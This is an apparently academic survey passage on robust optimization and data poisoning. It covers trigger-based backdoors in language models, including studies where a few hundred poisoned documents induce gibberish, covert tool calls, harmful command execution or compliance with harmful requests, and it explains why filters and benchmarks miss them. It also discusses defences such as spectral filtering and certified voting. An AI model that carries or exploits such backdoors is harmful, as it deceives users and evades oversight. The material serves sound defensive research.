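Training for the worst case in a total variation ball makes the problem worse, even though the ball seems the natural replacement because outliers are a small change in total variation. If the adversary can place 5% of the probability anywhere, an unbounded loss has an infinite worst case. Many methods therefore let the adversary change only the weights of the observed points. The adversary then gives more weight to the points with the highest loss, which are often the outliers.

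In case A of the running example, 5% of the readings are at 20 and the mean is 1.0. Suppose the adversary can shift 5% of the weight between readings, and the learner chooses the centre with the smallest worst-case squared error. The adversary takes weight from the readings nearest the centre and doubles the weight at 20, which raises the estimate to about 1.9.

Other divergences have the same effect. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. For a bounded loss and a small Kullback–Leibler ball of radius r, the worst case is roughly

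average loss + √(2r × variance of the loss).

The adversary raises the weight of every point with an above-average loss. This can help protect minority groups on which a model does badly, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* describes work by Duchi and Namkoong that uses such balls of distributions for this purpose. But a group with high losses may be a neglected minority or a batch of faulty records, and we can't tell which from the losses alone.

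Against outliers, a learner can do the opposite and choose the weights that make the loss smallest:

min over θ of min over Q in R of E_Q[ℓ(θ, Z)],

where R contains the distributions that the data might have followed before the corruption. In case A, the learner takes the 5% of the weight away from the readings at 20, and the estimate returns to about 0. The median has a similar explanation. Jiang and Xie give reading xᵢ a weight wᵢ, with the reciprocals 1/wᵢ adding up to n², and minimize Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − t)² over both the weights and t. The best weights are inversely proportional to the distances |xᵢ − t|. Substituting them turns the sum into the squared average distance, which is smallest at the median.

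*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* explains the contrast by the order of events. In DRO, the learner decides before the distribution changes, so it has to prepare for every possible change. In robust statistics, the learner decides after the corruption, so it sees the corrupted data and can try to undo the damage.

Undoing the corruption works when it left most points intact, because the learner can then look for a large clean subset. If every point may have moved slightly, no such subset exists. Optimism over a W1 ball would also wrongly favour models with large coefficients, because for absolute error it subtracts ρL from the average loss until the loss reaches zero. Pessimism about where the points lie is therefore reasonable even for local perturbations that happened before training.

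Optimism also makes the optimization harder. If the loss is convex in θ, the worst case over a fixed set of distributions is convex too, but the best case usually isn't, so an algorithm may settle on a poor choice of which points to trust.

### A Wasserstein ball that ignores some of the data

The first DRO method with optimal guarantees against both corruptions appeared in 2023. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, use an ambiguity set with two conditions:

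- Q is within outlier-robust Wasserstein distance ρ of the data, W1^ε ≤ ρ.
- Q has variance at most 1 in every direction.

In the regression example, replacing the faulty 5% brings the data back to the clean distribution, so ρ only has to cover local perturbation and sampling error. The second condition is needed because without it a fraction ε of Q could lie anywhere.

The excess loss is at most of order

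L*(ρ + √(dε)).

For d = 10, ε = 0.05, ρ = 0.1 and L* = 1, the two terms are 0.1 and 0.71. If the clean data have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the second term becomes ε√(d + log(1/ε)), or 0.18. No method can improve on the order of the first bound in general if we assume only the variance condition. But if the best model's loss depends on the data only through k linear combinations of the coordinates, k replaces d. Linear regression with one response has k = 1, which reduces the second term from 0.71 to 0.22.

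The variance condition makes the set awkward to compute with, so the practical version uses a simpler one. It first finds a rough centre z₀ by trimming each coordinate, then requires the average squared distance from z₀ to be at most σ². The worst case again has a dual form, now with two prices:

min over λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0 of { λ₁σ² + λ₂ρ + T( max over ξ of [ℓ(θ, ξ) − λ₁‖ξ − z₀‖² − λ₂‖ξ − z‖] ) }.

Here T drops the fraction ε of the data points with the smallest values of the inner maximum and averages the rest. (In finance this average is the conditional value at risk.)

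Dropping the smallest values can remove distant outliers even though outliers often have large losses, provided the loss grows more slowly than the adversary's penalties. For an outlier at distance 100 from z₀, the adversary incurs a penalty of 10,000λ₁ for leaving it there or 100λ₂ for moving it to the centre. Either penalty makes the outlier's value very low, so T drops it. The method is thus pessimistic about outliers as well, and excludes distant ones through the limit on spread. False points among the good ones can stay in, and the term √(dε) allows for them.

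For absolute error, the whole problem becomes a convex program of finite size. To match the best guarantee, the analyst must know, at least up to constant factors, the size of the local perturbation and either ε or σ. Upper bounds on all three give a weaker guarantee.

In the main experiment, the clean responses are an exact linear function of nine inputs. The corruption adds 0.1 to the response at 90% of the points and replaces the other 10% with outliers whose inputs are eight times too large and whose responses follow a slope of −8 instead of 1. Nietert and colleagues average 20 runs for each of several sample sizes between 10 and 100. Their method had a low excess loss when they set ε, the assumed fraction of outliers, to the true 10% or to 20%, but not when they set it to zero. Overestimating ε therefore seems safer here than underestimating it. These are small synthetic problems with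 one pattern of outliers, so the results confirm the theory but are little evidence of performance on large real data sets.

### Cleaning first, planning for the worst second

An analyst could also remove the outliers first and then apply ordinary Wasserstein DRO to the remaining data. Nietert and colleagues tried this in 2023 with standard filtering and found the guarantee "highly suboptimal". In 2024, they made it work with W2Project, their algorithm for learning a whole distribution under both kinds of corruption.

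Suppose the cleaned data are within W1 distance τ of the clean distribution in every k-dimensional projection, and each model's loss depends on only k linear combinations of the coordinates. Then DRO over an ordinary W1 ball around the cleaned data, with radius of order τ, has excess loss of order L*τ.

This is surprising because the clean distribution's distance from the cleaned data in all d dimensions can be much larger than τ, which puts it well outside the ball. For any one model, however, the adversary can move the cleaned points along just the k directions that affect that model's loss, and match the clean distribution in those directions. The resulting distribution lies in the ball, and the model has exactly the same loss on it as on the clean distribution.

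The gain is largest in the sampling error, which shrinks like n^(−1/k) instead of n^(−1/d) when k is at least 3. For n = 10,000, d = 10 and k = 3, n^(−1/k) is 0.046 and n^(−1/d) is 0.40. This comparison leaves out other factors that depend on the dimension.

DRO is still useful after the data have been cleaned. Ordinary training on the cleaned data would have an excess loss of at most τ times the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the best model and the chosen model. The chosen model's constant could be very large, because ordinary training doesn't discourage steep models. The DRO penalty removes that constant from the bound. In their conference talk *Robust learning with local and global adversarial corruptions*, Nietert, Shafiee and Goldfeld state the more general principle that if the cleaning step has the best possible Wasserstein error, DRO afterwards gives the best possible decision.

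### Lévy–Prokhorov sets

In the worst case over a Lévy–Prokhorov ball, the adversary moves every point to the place within distance ρ where the loss is highest, then moves the fraction ε of points with the lowest losses to where the loss is highest overall. If the loss can't exceed 10 and ε = 0.05, the second step adds up to 0.5 to the average. If the loss is unbounded, the worst-case average is infinite.

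Bennouna and Van Parys combine this ball with a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius r in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (2022). The first ball covers corruption of the data, and the second covers sampling error. They prove that the worst-case loss is at least the true loss for all decisions at once, except with probability at most

(4/η)^m · e^(−rn).

Here η is a small margin added to both limits of the Lévy–Prokhorov ball, and m is the number of balls of radius η needed to cover the space of possible data points. For η = 0.1 and m = 10, the first factor is about 10¹⁶. With n = 1,000, the bound is useless for r = 0.01 but is two in a million for r = 0.05. In high dimensions m becomes very large, and so does the sample size needed.

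The result is a safe upper limit on the loss, but the chosen decision may not be close to the best one. Nietert and colleagues point out that this line of work doesn't analyze minimax optimality or Huber contamination. The worst-case distribution also keeps any high-loss outliers already in the data.

### Prediction intervals for shifted data

Lévy–Prokhorov sets are easier to use when the target is a quantile. Conformal prediction turns a model's predictions into intervals that contain the true response with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The analyst runs the model on a separate calibration set and records a score for each point, here the absolute error. The 90% quantile of the scores, with a small correction for sample size, becomes the half-width of the interval. This works for any model if the new data follow the same distribution as the calibration data.

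Aolaritei and colleagues let the new data come from any distribution in a Lévy–Prokhorov ball around the calibration distribution. They show that the distribution of scores then stays within a one-dimensional Lévy–Prokhorov ball, however many inputs the model has. When the interval is computed, outliers raise the required quantile from 90% to 90% + ε, and local perturbation separately adds the largest change it can cause in a score.

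Suppose the prediction errors are standard normal, 5% of future cases can be outliers, and the responses of the others can shift by 0.1. The prediction interval's half-width then rises from the 90% quantile of the absolute errors, 1.64, to the 95% quantile plus 0.1, or 2.06. If the inputs can shift too, the amount added to the quantile depends on how sharply the model's prediction changes with its inputs. Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs and wildlife-camera images with a real distribution shift, and reported that it maintained coverage with prediction sets of reasonable size. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the same two adjustments to safe planning in changing environments.

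The outliers here are future cases that the interval has to cover, so they can't be discarded. The interval may miss 10% of all cases, and outliers account for part of that 10%. Once ε reaches 10%, the required quantile is 100%. If outliers can be arbitrarily far away, no finite interval can guarantee 90% coverage when ε exceeds 10%.

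## A few poisoned examples in a training set

Data poisoning is the outlier model applied to machine learning, where an attacker corrupts a small fraction ε of the training examples. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), a framework for proving how much poisoning can change a trained model, distinguishes this threat from one in which every example changes by a limited amount.

Robust statistics limits how much poisoning can raise the average loss on clean data. With a convex loss, for example, Sever guarantees an average loss within order √ε of the minimum. This helps against an attacker who wants to make the model worse overall, but many attackers have narrower goals.

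### Why a backdoor hardly affects the average loss

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase in a text or a small mark on an image. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the trigger occurs in one clean input in a million. Even if the model goes wrong every time the trigger appears, its average loss rises by at most 0.000001. For ε = 0.0001, a bound of order ε allows an increase about a hundred times as large, and a bound of order √ε allows one about ten thousand times as large, so a model with a backdoor can satisfy either bound.

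A better estimator would not help, by the same two-point argument used earlier for unavoidable errors. Take two distributions of text that are identical except that the trigger is followed by ordinary text in one and gibberish in the other. If the trigger has probability q, their total variation distance is at most q. An adversary who controls a fraction q of the data can turn either distribution into the other, so no algorithm can tell from the data alone which continuation is genuine. Any defence needs outside knowledge, for instance that real documents rarely turn into gibberish halfway through.

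Average loss can be insensitive to poisoning even without a trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that when the loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum, poisoning a fraction ε of the data moves the fitted parameters by order ε. The loss on clean data is flat at its minimum, so this move typically raises it only by order ε². In their language-model training runs, however, the loss grew like a fractional power of ε, and the power changed with the model's size and the stage of training.

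A regression model with heavy-tailed clean data and a learner that clips large values reproduces fractional powers of ε, the fraction of the data that is poisoned. A high clipping level preserves rare but informative values but gives the poison more influence. If the probability of a value above t falls like 1/t³, the best clipping level gives an excess loss of order ε^(4/3) when data are ample, and of order ε^(3/5) when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the sample size. For ε = 0.001, these powers are 0.0001 and about 0.016. The experiments measured general quality on clean text, so they don't show how easily poisoned data can create a backdoor.

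### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. The researchers, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch.

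The researchers trained models of each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule of thumb, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To detect it, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant visibly degraded output. The attack did not work reliably on any model size with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked on every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of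 the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The results were similar but not identical across model sizes. In Anthropic's published charts, the increase with 250 documents ended at about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 for the two largest. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes largely overlapped.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They continued pretraining a model with 6.9 billion parameters on data that included poisoned examples, which trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. They also fine-tuned a model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialized data set, to add a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests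 it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

The study did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues also note that they tested only a narrow range of behaviours. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, some of which earlier researchers found harder to implant. The company considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model.

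### A fixed number is a shrinking fraction

If an attack needs m poisoned documents regardless of the collection's size n, then the poisoned fraction ε = m/n shrinks toward zero as n grows. Between the smallest and the largest model in the study, √ε falls from 0.0059 to 0.0013. A guarantee of order √ε therefore becomes almost five times as strong, yet the backdoor works at least as well on the largest model.

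In mean estimation, 250 outliers in a collection this large would be negligible. As shown earlier, outliers do not worsen the rate for estimating a normal mean until their number reaches the order of √(dn). If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest training set contains 260 million of them, so √n alone is about 16,000.

The number of poisoned documents probably matters more than their fraction because the trigger phrase almost never appears in clean data. Nearly all the documents that contain it are poisoned, and adding more clean text does not change that. The model's response to the trigger is in effect a separate quantity to estimate, with its own ε close to 1. A phrase that is common in clean text should be harder to exploit because the clean examples would counteract the poisoned ones.

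*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers another part of the explanation. In its model, the clean data form two normally distributed classes. The attacker takes a fraction ε of one class, shifts it by a distance α in the trigger direction, and relabels it as the other class. The paper calculates how large α must be for the backdoor to work.

In a linear classifier, the poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to εα. The trigger then moves an input a distance α in the direction of that shift, so the effect is proportional to εα². To keep the effect the same size as ε shrinks, α must grow like ε^(−1/2). A model that can learn new features learns one that responds to the trigger. This makes the effect proportional to εα⁴, so α only has to grow like ε^(−1/4). In both cases, accuracy on clean inputs changes only by order ε².

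From the smallest to the largest model in the 250-document study, the poisoned fraction fell by a factor of about 22. According to these formulas, the trigger would have to become 4.7 times as strong for a linear classifier and 2.2 times as strong for a model that learns features. The theory explains why small fractions can suffice, but it does not predict that a constant number of poisoned documents would. It also assumes unlimited data and a learned feature that points exactly in the best direction for detecting the trigger.

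### Follow-up experiments in 2026

*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The backdoor made the model call software tools covertly, and a run counted as successful if this happened on at least 90% of triggered prompts. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoned fraction, but the number of clean examples varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test than the 2025 fine-tuning experiment, where it varied a hundredfold. The clean examples helped confine the behaviour to triggered prompts. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models showed the behaviour on at most 2% of untriggered prompts.

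The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares versions of one model with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and finds that the larger one needs fewer. The evidence for the larger model is limited, with at most four runs per setting and only one in the settings with more poisoned examples.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives post-training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor, which made an agent run a harmful command, survived all the later stages. Poisoned models did about as well as clean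 ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

| Parameters | More effective trigger | Less effective trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13% | 2% |
| 1.7 billion | 52% | 4% |
| 4 billion | 93% | 11% |

Poisoning 0.1% of the training data here would take about 500,000 documents. In a single run of the largest model, 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that sufficed in the 2025 study, gave the less effective trigger a success rate of 1.4%. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour, and a more complicated one may need far more. All three model sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so the results show the effect of model size but do not show whether the number or the fraction of poisoned documents matters.

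*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026) found the opposite effect of size. It studied poison planted in public discussions to make models favour one name over another. After fine-tuning on instructions, the smallest model (65 million parameters) kept about 40% of the poison's effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. This poison shifted a general preference and needed no trigger, which may explain the opposite result. Whether post-training removes more or less of the poison from larger models may thus depend on the behaviour the poison targets. The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments has only 13 billion parameters.

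### Searching for poison in learned features

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced the first defence against backdoors to apply high-dimensional robust statistics. Its experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Poisoning 250 images, equal to 5% of one class, made a network misclassify about 90% of test images that contained the trigger. The network's accuracy on clean images stayed at 92–93%.

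Tran and colleagues train the network on all the data, including the poison, and then filter each class once. They apply the filter to learned features, the numbers that a late layer of the network computes from each image. They remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned ones, and train a new network on the rest.

In many tests this removed all or nearly all of the poison, and the backdoor stopped working. In two examples, the poison had increased the spread of the features along their widest direction by about 30% and 80%. The method failed on the raw pixels, where a small mark adds little variation compared with the ordinary differences between photographs. The network amplifies the mark during training because the mark reliably predicts the false label. Tran and colleagues also tried robust optimization methods designed to protect average accuracy, but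 these did not reliably detect the poisoned images.

Their theorem gives a condition for success. If the clean and poisoned features each have variance at most σ² in every direction, the filter can separate them when the squared distance between their means is at least

6σ²/ε.

At that distance the poison adds about 6σ² to the variance, enough to stand out. For σ = 1, the means must be 11 apart when ε = 0.05 and about 1,900 apart when ε = 0.0000016, the poisoned share of the training data for the largest model in the 2025 study. As a collection grows, a fixed number of poisoned documents therefore becomes harder to find by its effect on the variance.

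*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code, again computing the mean features separately for each label. Web text used for pretraining has no such labels, so a defender would have to search all of it at once or find another way to divide it.

Clean text is also far from stable in the sense that filtering requires. It contains small clusters, such as rare languages, legal notices and tables of figures, and removing one can noticeably change the variance in some direction. Suppose 1% of the documents are in a language whose features lie 30 standard deviations from the rest. They add about 0.01 × 30² = 9 to the variance in that direction. Poisoned documents at the same distance that make up 0.001% of the data add only about 0.009. A filter would remove the rare language first and might stop before it reached the poison. Heavy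 tails cause a similar problem, because genuine extreme documents can add more variance than a handful of poisoned ones.

Learned features also violate the outlier model's assumption that clean points stay where they were. The network that computes the features was trained on the poisoned data, so a few poisoned documents can shift the features of every clean document. In feature space, the corruption therefore combines outliers with a local perturbation whose size the defender does not know. The separation theorem takes the two groups of features as given, so it does not limit this shift.

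*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) starts from the observation that models usually learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, so the poison tends to have a low loss. A method that discards high-loss points would keep it. Some clean examples have an equally low loss, so no fixed loss threshold separates the two groups exactly. The paper proposes training one model to exaggerate the backdoor, using it to identify the poison, and training a second model on the remaining data.

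*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) requires the data that such a defence keeps to contain almost no poison, a much stricter demand than in mean estimation. If a filter catches 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents, ε falls tenfold and any bound on the average loss improves, but the remaining 250 documents could still be enough for a gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters must catch almost all poisoned examples. As a more practical safeguard for agents, they recommend checking commands before they run.

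*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender who already has enough labelled examples of a backdoor's trigger can recover the trigger rule, provided the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned data. The attack works only if the training procedure learns the rule from those labels, so a defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and recover the rule to about the same accuracy. The theorem does not provide a way to obtain these examples, which can be very hard to find if the trigger is rare.

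### Voting among separately trained models

Partition-based defences avoid the problem of recognizing poison. The defender uses a fixed rule to divide the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and lets the models vote. One added or deleted example affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. If the leading answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, and

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1,

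then no k changes to the data can alter the result, because each changed vote narrows the gap by at most 2. Replacing an example counts as two changes, one deletion and one addition, since the new example may land in a different part.

This certificate needs no assumption about tails, clusters or features. It applies to each input separately, including inputs with a trigger, and is stated for a number of poisoned examples rather than a fraction, so it addresses the threat that a bound on the average loss misses. It guarantees only that the models give the same answer as they would have if trained on the unpoisoned data, and that answer may be wrong. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, which *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) defines as the share of test inputs that are correctly classified and certified for a given number of poisoned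 examples.

Each model, however, learns from only a small part of the data. Certifying an answer against 250 added documents requires a lead of 501 votes, and so at least 501 models even if they all agree. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 501 models leaves about 520 million for each, less than a twentieth of what the smallest model in the 2025 study normally received. Answering each query would also require running all 501 models.

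If only the labels can be false, the models can share features learned from all the inputs. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) describes a version that learns these features without labels, so false labels cannot distort them, and uses the separate parts only for the final classifiers. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the idea to networks of linked records. Its rule assigns each link or label to a part using only information that the attacker cannot change, so changing one link or label never moves another to a different part.

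Language models pose a further difficulty because they generate text one token at a time, and changing one token can alter everything after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes a guarantee that the text stays exactly the same from a guarantee that a particular harmful output does not appear. The second guarantee often holds against much more poisoning. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, with 50 votes for A, 45 for B and 5 for a harmful token C. Changing three votes is enough for B to overtake A, but C needs at least 29 changed votes to win.

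Ghitu and Wicker certified an agent's choice of tools against changes to as much as 0.5% of its training data. In other tests, with up to nine examples changed, they ruled out specified harmful outputs over stretches of more than 20 tokens in more than 90% of cases. The vote cut the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. These results concern post-training, which uses much smaller data sets than pretraining. Running many models for each answer is still slow, and fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee.

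## Small changes to every training example or every input

Filtering and voting both require most of the training examples to be untouched. If an adversary changes every example slightly, this requirement isn't met, and the trained model may fail on ordinary inputs that contain no trigger. An adversary can also make small changes after training, to the inputs the model has to classify.

### Images that spoil a training set

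In 2021 several groups found ways to alter training images imperceptibly so that models trained on them fail. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, call such alterations delusive attacks and worry about companies that collect training data from untrusted websites. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted to use the alterations for protection, so that people could post photographs that nobody could train a model on without permission.

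Ordinary training lowers the loss by adjusting only the parameters θ. Huang and colleagues also adjust each training image x, with label y, by adding noise δ that lowers the loss further:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ρ of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value, and ρ = 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The procedure alternates between a few steps of training and a few changes to the noise. Each finished image produces almost no loss, so it gives a network that later trains on it little signal for learning what the image shows.

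In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues added this noise to every training image in CIFAR-10 and left the test images unchanged. A standard ResNet-18 network reached 94.77% accuracy on the test images after training on clean data, but only 19.93% after training on the altered data. Random guessing would give 10%. Three other networks, which were not used to compute the noise, scored between 19% and 29%.

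The noise can also be much simpler. Tao and colleagues drew one random pattern for each class and added it to every image in that class, which reduced accuracy to 10%. The network can identify the class more easily from the pattern than from the picture, so it learns the pattern, which the test images don't contain. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, used a linear classifier to compute noise in under a minute on one graphics processor, and this noise reduced accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77%.

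### Nothing for a filter to remove

In the outlier model, these attacks correspond to ε = 1. Tao and colleagues point out that even a perfect detector would not help, because discarding every altered image would leave no training data.

A filter based on variance would not detect the change, because adding the same pattern to every image in a class leaves the covariance within that class unchanged, apart from the effect of a few colour values cut off at the ends of the scale. This is case B of the running example, repeated once per class.

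The attack is weak when some of the data is left clean, whereas a backdoor can work with 250 poisoned documents among millions. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of the images and left 20% clean, accuracy was 86.85%, slightly better than the 84.30% from training on the clean 20% alone. The network learned very little from the altered images, but they didn't stop it from learning from the clean ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that, in general, altering only part of the data cannot reduce accuracy much. But *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adding its altered images to a clean half of the data reduced accuracy from 91.16% to 69.68%.

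People can protect their own pictures by altering only those. Huang and colleagues altered the photographs of 50 of the more than 10,000 people in a face-recognition training set. The trained model recognized those 50 people in 16% of their unaltered photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. It could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned general facial features from the other people's photographs.

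### Why adversarial training limits the damage

Tao and colleagues describe the attack as a W∞ perturbation. Each image moves by at most ρ and keeps its label, so the corrupted distribution P′ lies in a W∞ ball of radius ρ around the clean distribution P. Since distance is symmetric, P also lies in the ball of radius ρ around P′, the distribution the learner has data from.

Pair each clean image x with its corrupted version x′. The two are at most ρ apart, so the loss at x cannot exceed the largest loss within ρ of x′. Averaging over all pairs gives

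average loss on P ≤ average over (x′, y) of [ max over ‖u − x′‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ(θ, u, y) ].

Adversarial training tries to minimize the right-hand side, which involves only the corrupted data. The inequality holds for any classifier and any distribution, as long as the learner's ρ is at least as large as the attacker's. If it is smaller, the clean image may lie outside the region the learner searches. A ρ larger than the attacker's keeps the bound valid but makes it looser.

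Tao and colleagues also analyse a model with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. One strong feature has mean y, and many weak features each have mean 0.01y, all with variance 1. With 40,000 weak features, the best classifier for clean data uses all the features and is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can move every weak feature by 0.02 can change their means from 0.01y to −0.01y. Ordinary training on the altered data then gives the weak features weights with the wrong sign, and the resulting classifier is right on only 9% of clean inputs. Adversarial training with ρ = 0.02 ignores the weak features, because a change of that size can reverse their means, and the classifier it produces is right on 84% of clean inputs using the strong feature alone.

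The experiments on CIFAR-10 show a similar recovery. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on clean test images, with ρ = 8/255.

| Alteration of the training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 85.2% |
| Separate noise per image, towards a wrong class | 15.7% | 84.2% |
| Separate noise per image, towards the right class | 61.4% | 86.7% |
| One pattern per class, towards a wrong class | 9.4% | 86.4% |
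| One pattern per class, towards the right class | 13.6% | 83.2% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.1% | 84.6% |

Training with random noise instead of the worst perturbation hardly helped. The top row shows that the defence lowers accuracy by more than nine percentage points when nobody has tampered with the data.

### How well protection holds up

Huang and colleagues found that adversarial training restored accuracy to 79% on their protected images. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) responded with noise that minimizes the adversarial training loss. The inequality above implies that if the learner's ρ covers the noise and the adversarial loss is low on the whole corrupted distribution, the clean loss must be low too. The noise therefore works best when the learner chooses a ρ too small to cover it.

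Countermeasures that need less computation can also work. In tests by Liu and colleagues, converting the images to greyscale raised accuracy on data with the 2021 noise from 25% to 89%, as high as for clean greyscale images. With the 2022 noise, accuracy reached 69%. In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) let a network learn the shortcut, then search combinations of up to 18 image transformations for those that raise its loss most, since these are likely to destroy the shortcut. Training on the transformed images gave 80.0% accuracy on the 2021 noise, compared with 77.3% for random combinations. Random combinations did better on two kinds of protection that were not used in the search.

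A more basic problem is that many people start from a pretrained network, which can weaken the protection. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested protections on networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With the 2021 noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 16% for a network trained from scratch and 62% for a pretrained one. With another method, the figures were 11% and 83%. The pretrained network reached 84% on clean data.

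Li and colleagues propose noise that ties each image to a wrong class strongly enough to override what the network learned in pretraining, which lowers the pretrained network's accuracy to 14%. Ordinary JPEG compression leaves this protection largely intact, but very heavy compression raises accuracy to 68%, compared with 74% for clean images compressed as heavily. A determined user can therefore defeat the protection with a moderate loss of accuracy.

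Ye, Su and Qian (2025) found in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* that images protected against classification remain useful for other tasks, such as dividing a scene into regions. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024) certifies an upper limit on the accuracy that a classifier can get from protected data, but only if the classifier's parameters lie in a particular region. Someone who takes data without permission has no reason to use only classifiers in that region. The taker also has more time, because the owner must choose the noise before posting an image, while the taker can choose a countermeasure years later. Glaze and Nightshade, two tools that add perturbations to protect images, face the same difficulty. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) examines them with LightShed, a system that suppresses an image's content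 and amplifies the protective pattern.

### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are small perturbations of test inputs. If each input can move by at most ρ and keeps its label, the altered test distribution lies in a W∞ ball around the clean one. Adversarial training prepares for this by solving

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ(θ, x′, y) ].

The formula is the same as for corrupted training data, except that the ball now surrounds clean training examples and the perturbation has not happened yet.

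The inner step searches for the worst x′. A common method, projected gradient descent, calculates how the loss changes with each colour value and moves every value a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. It brings any value that has moved more than ρ back to the limit, then repeats. The outer step changes θ to reduce the loss at the resulting x′. With ten iterations of the inner search per outer step, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. The search may miss the worst x′, so a low adversarial training loss does not prove that a model is robust.

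RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from the leaderboard with ordinary models.

| Images and permitted change | Mean accuracy, clean | Mean accuracy, attacked | Mean loss of clean accuracy |
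|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

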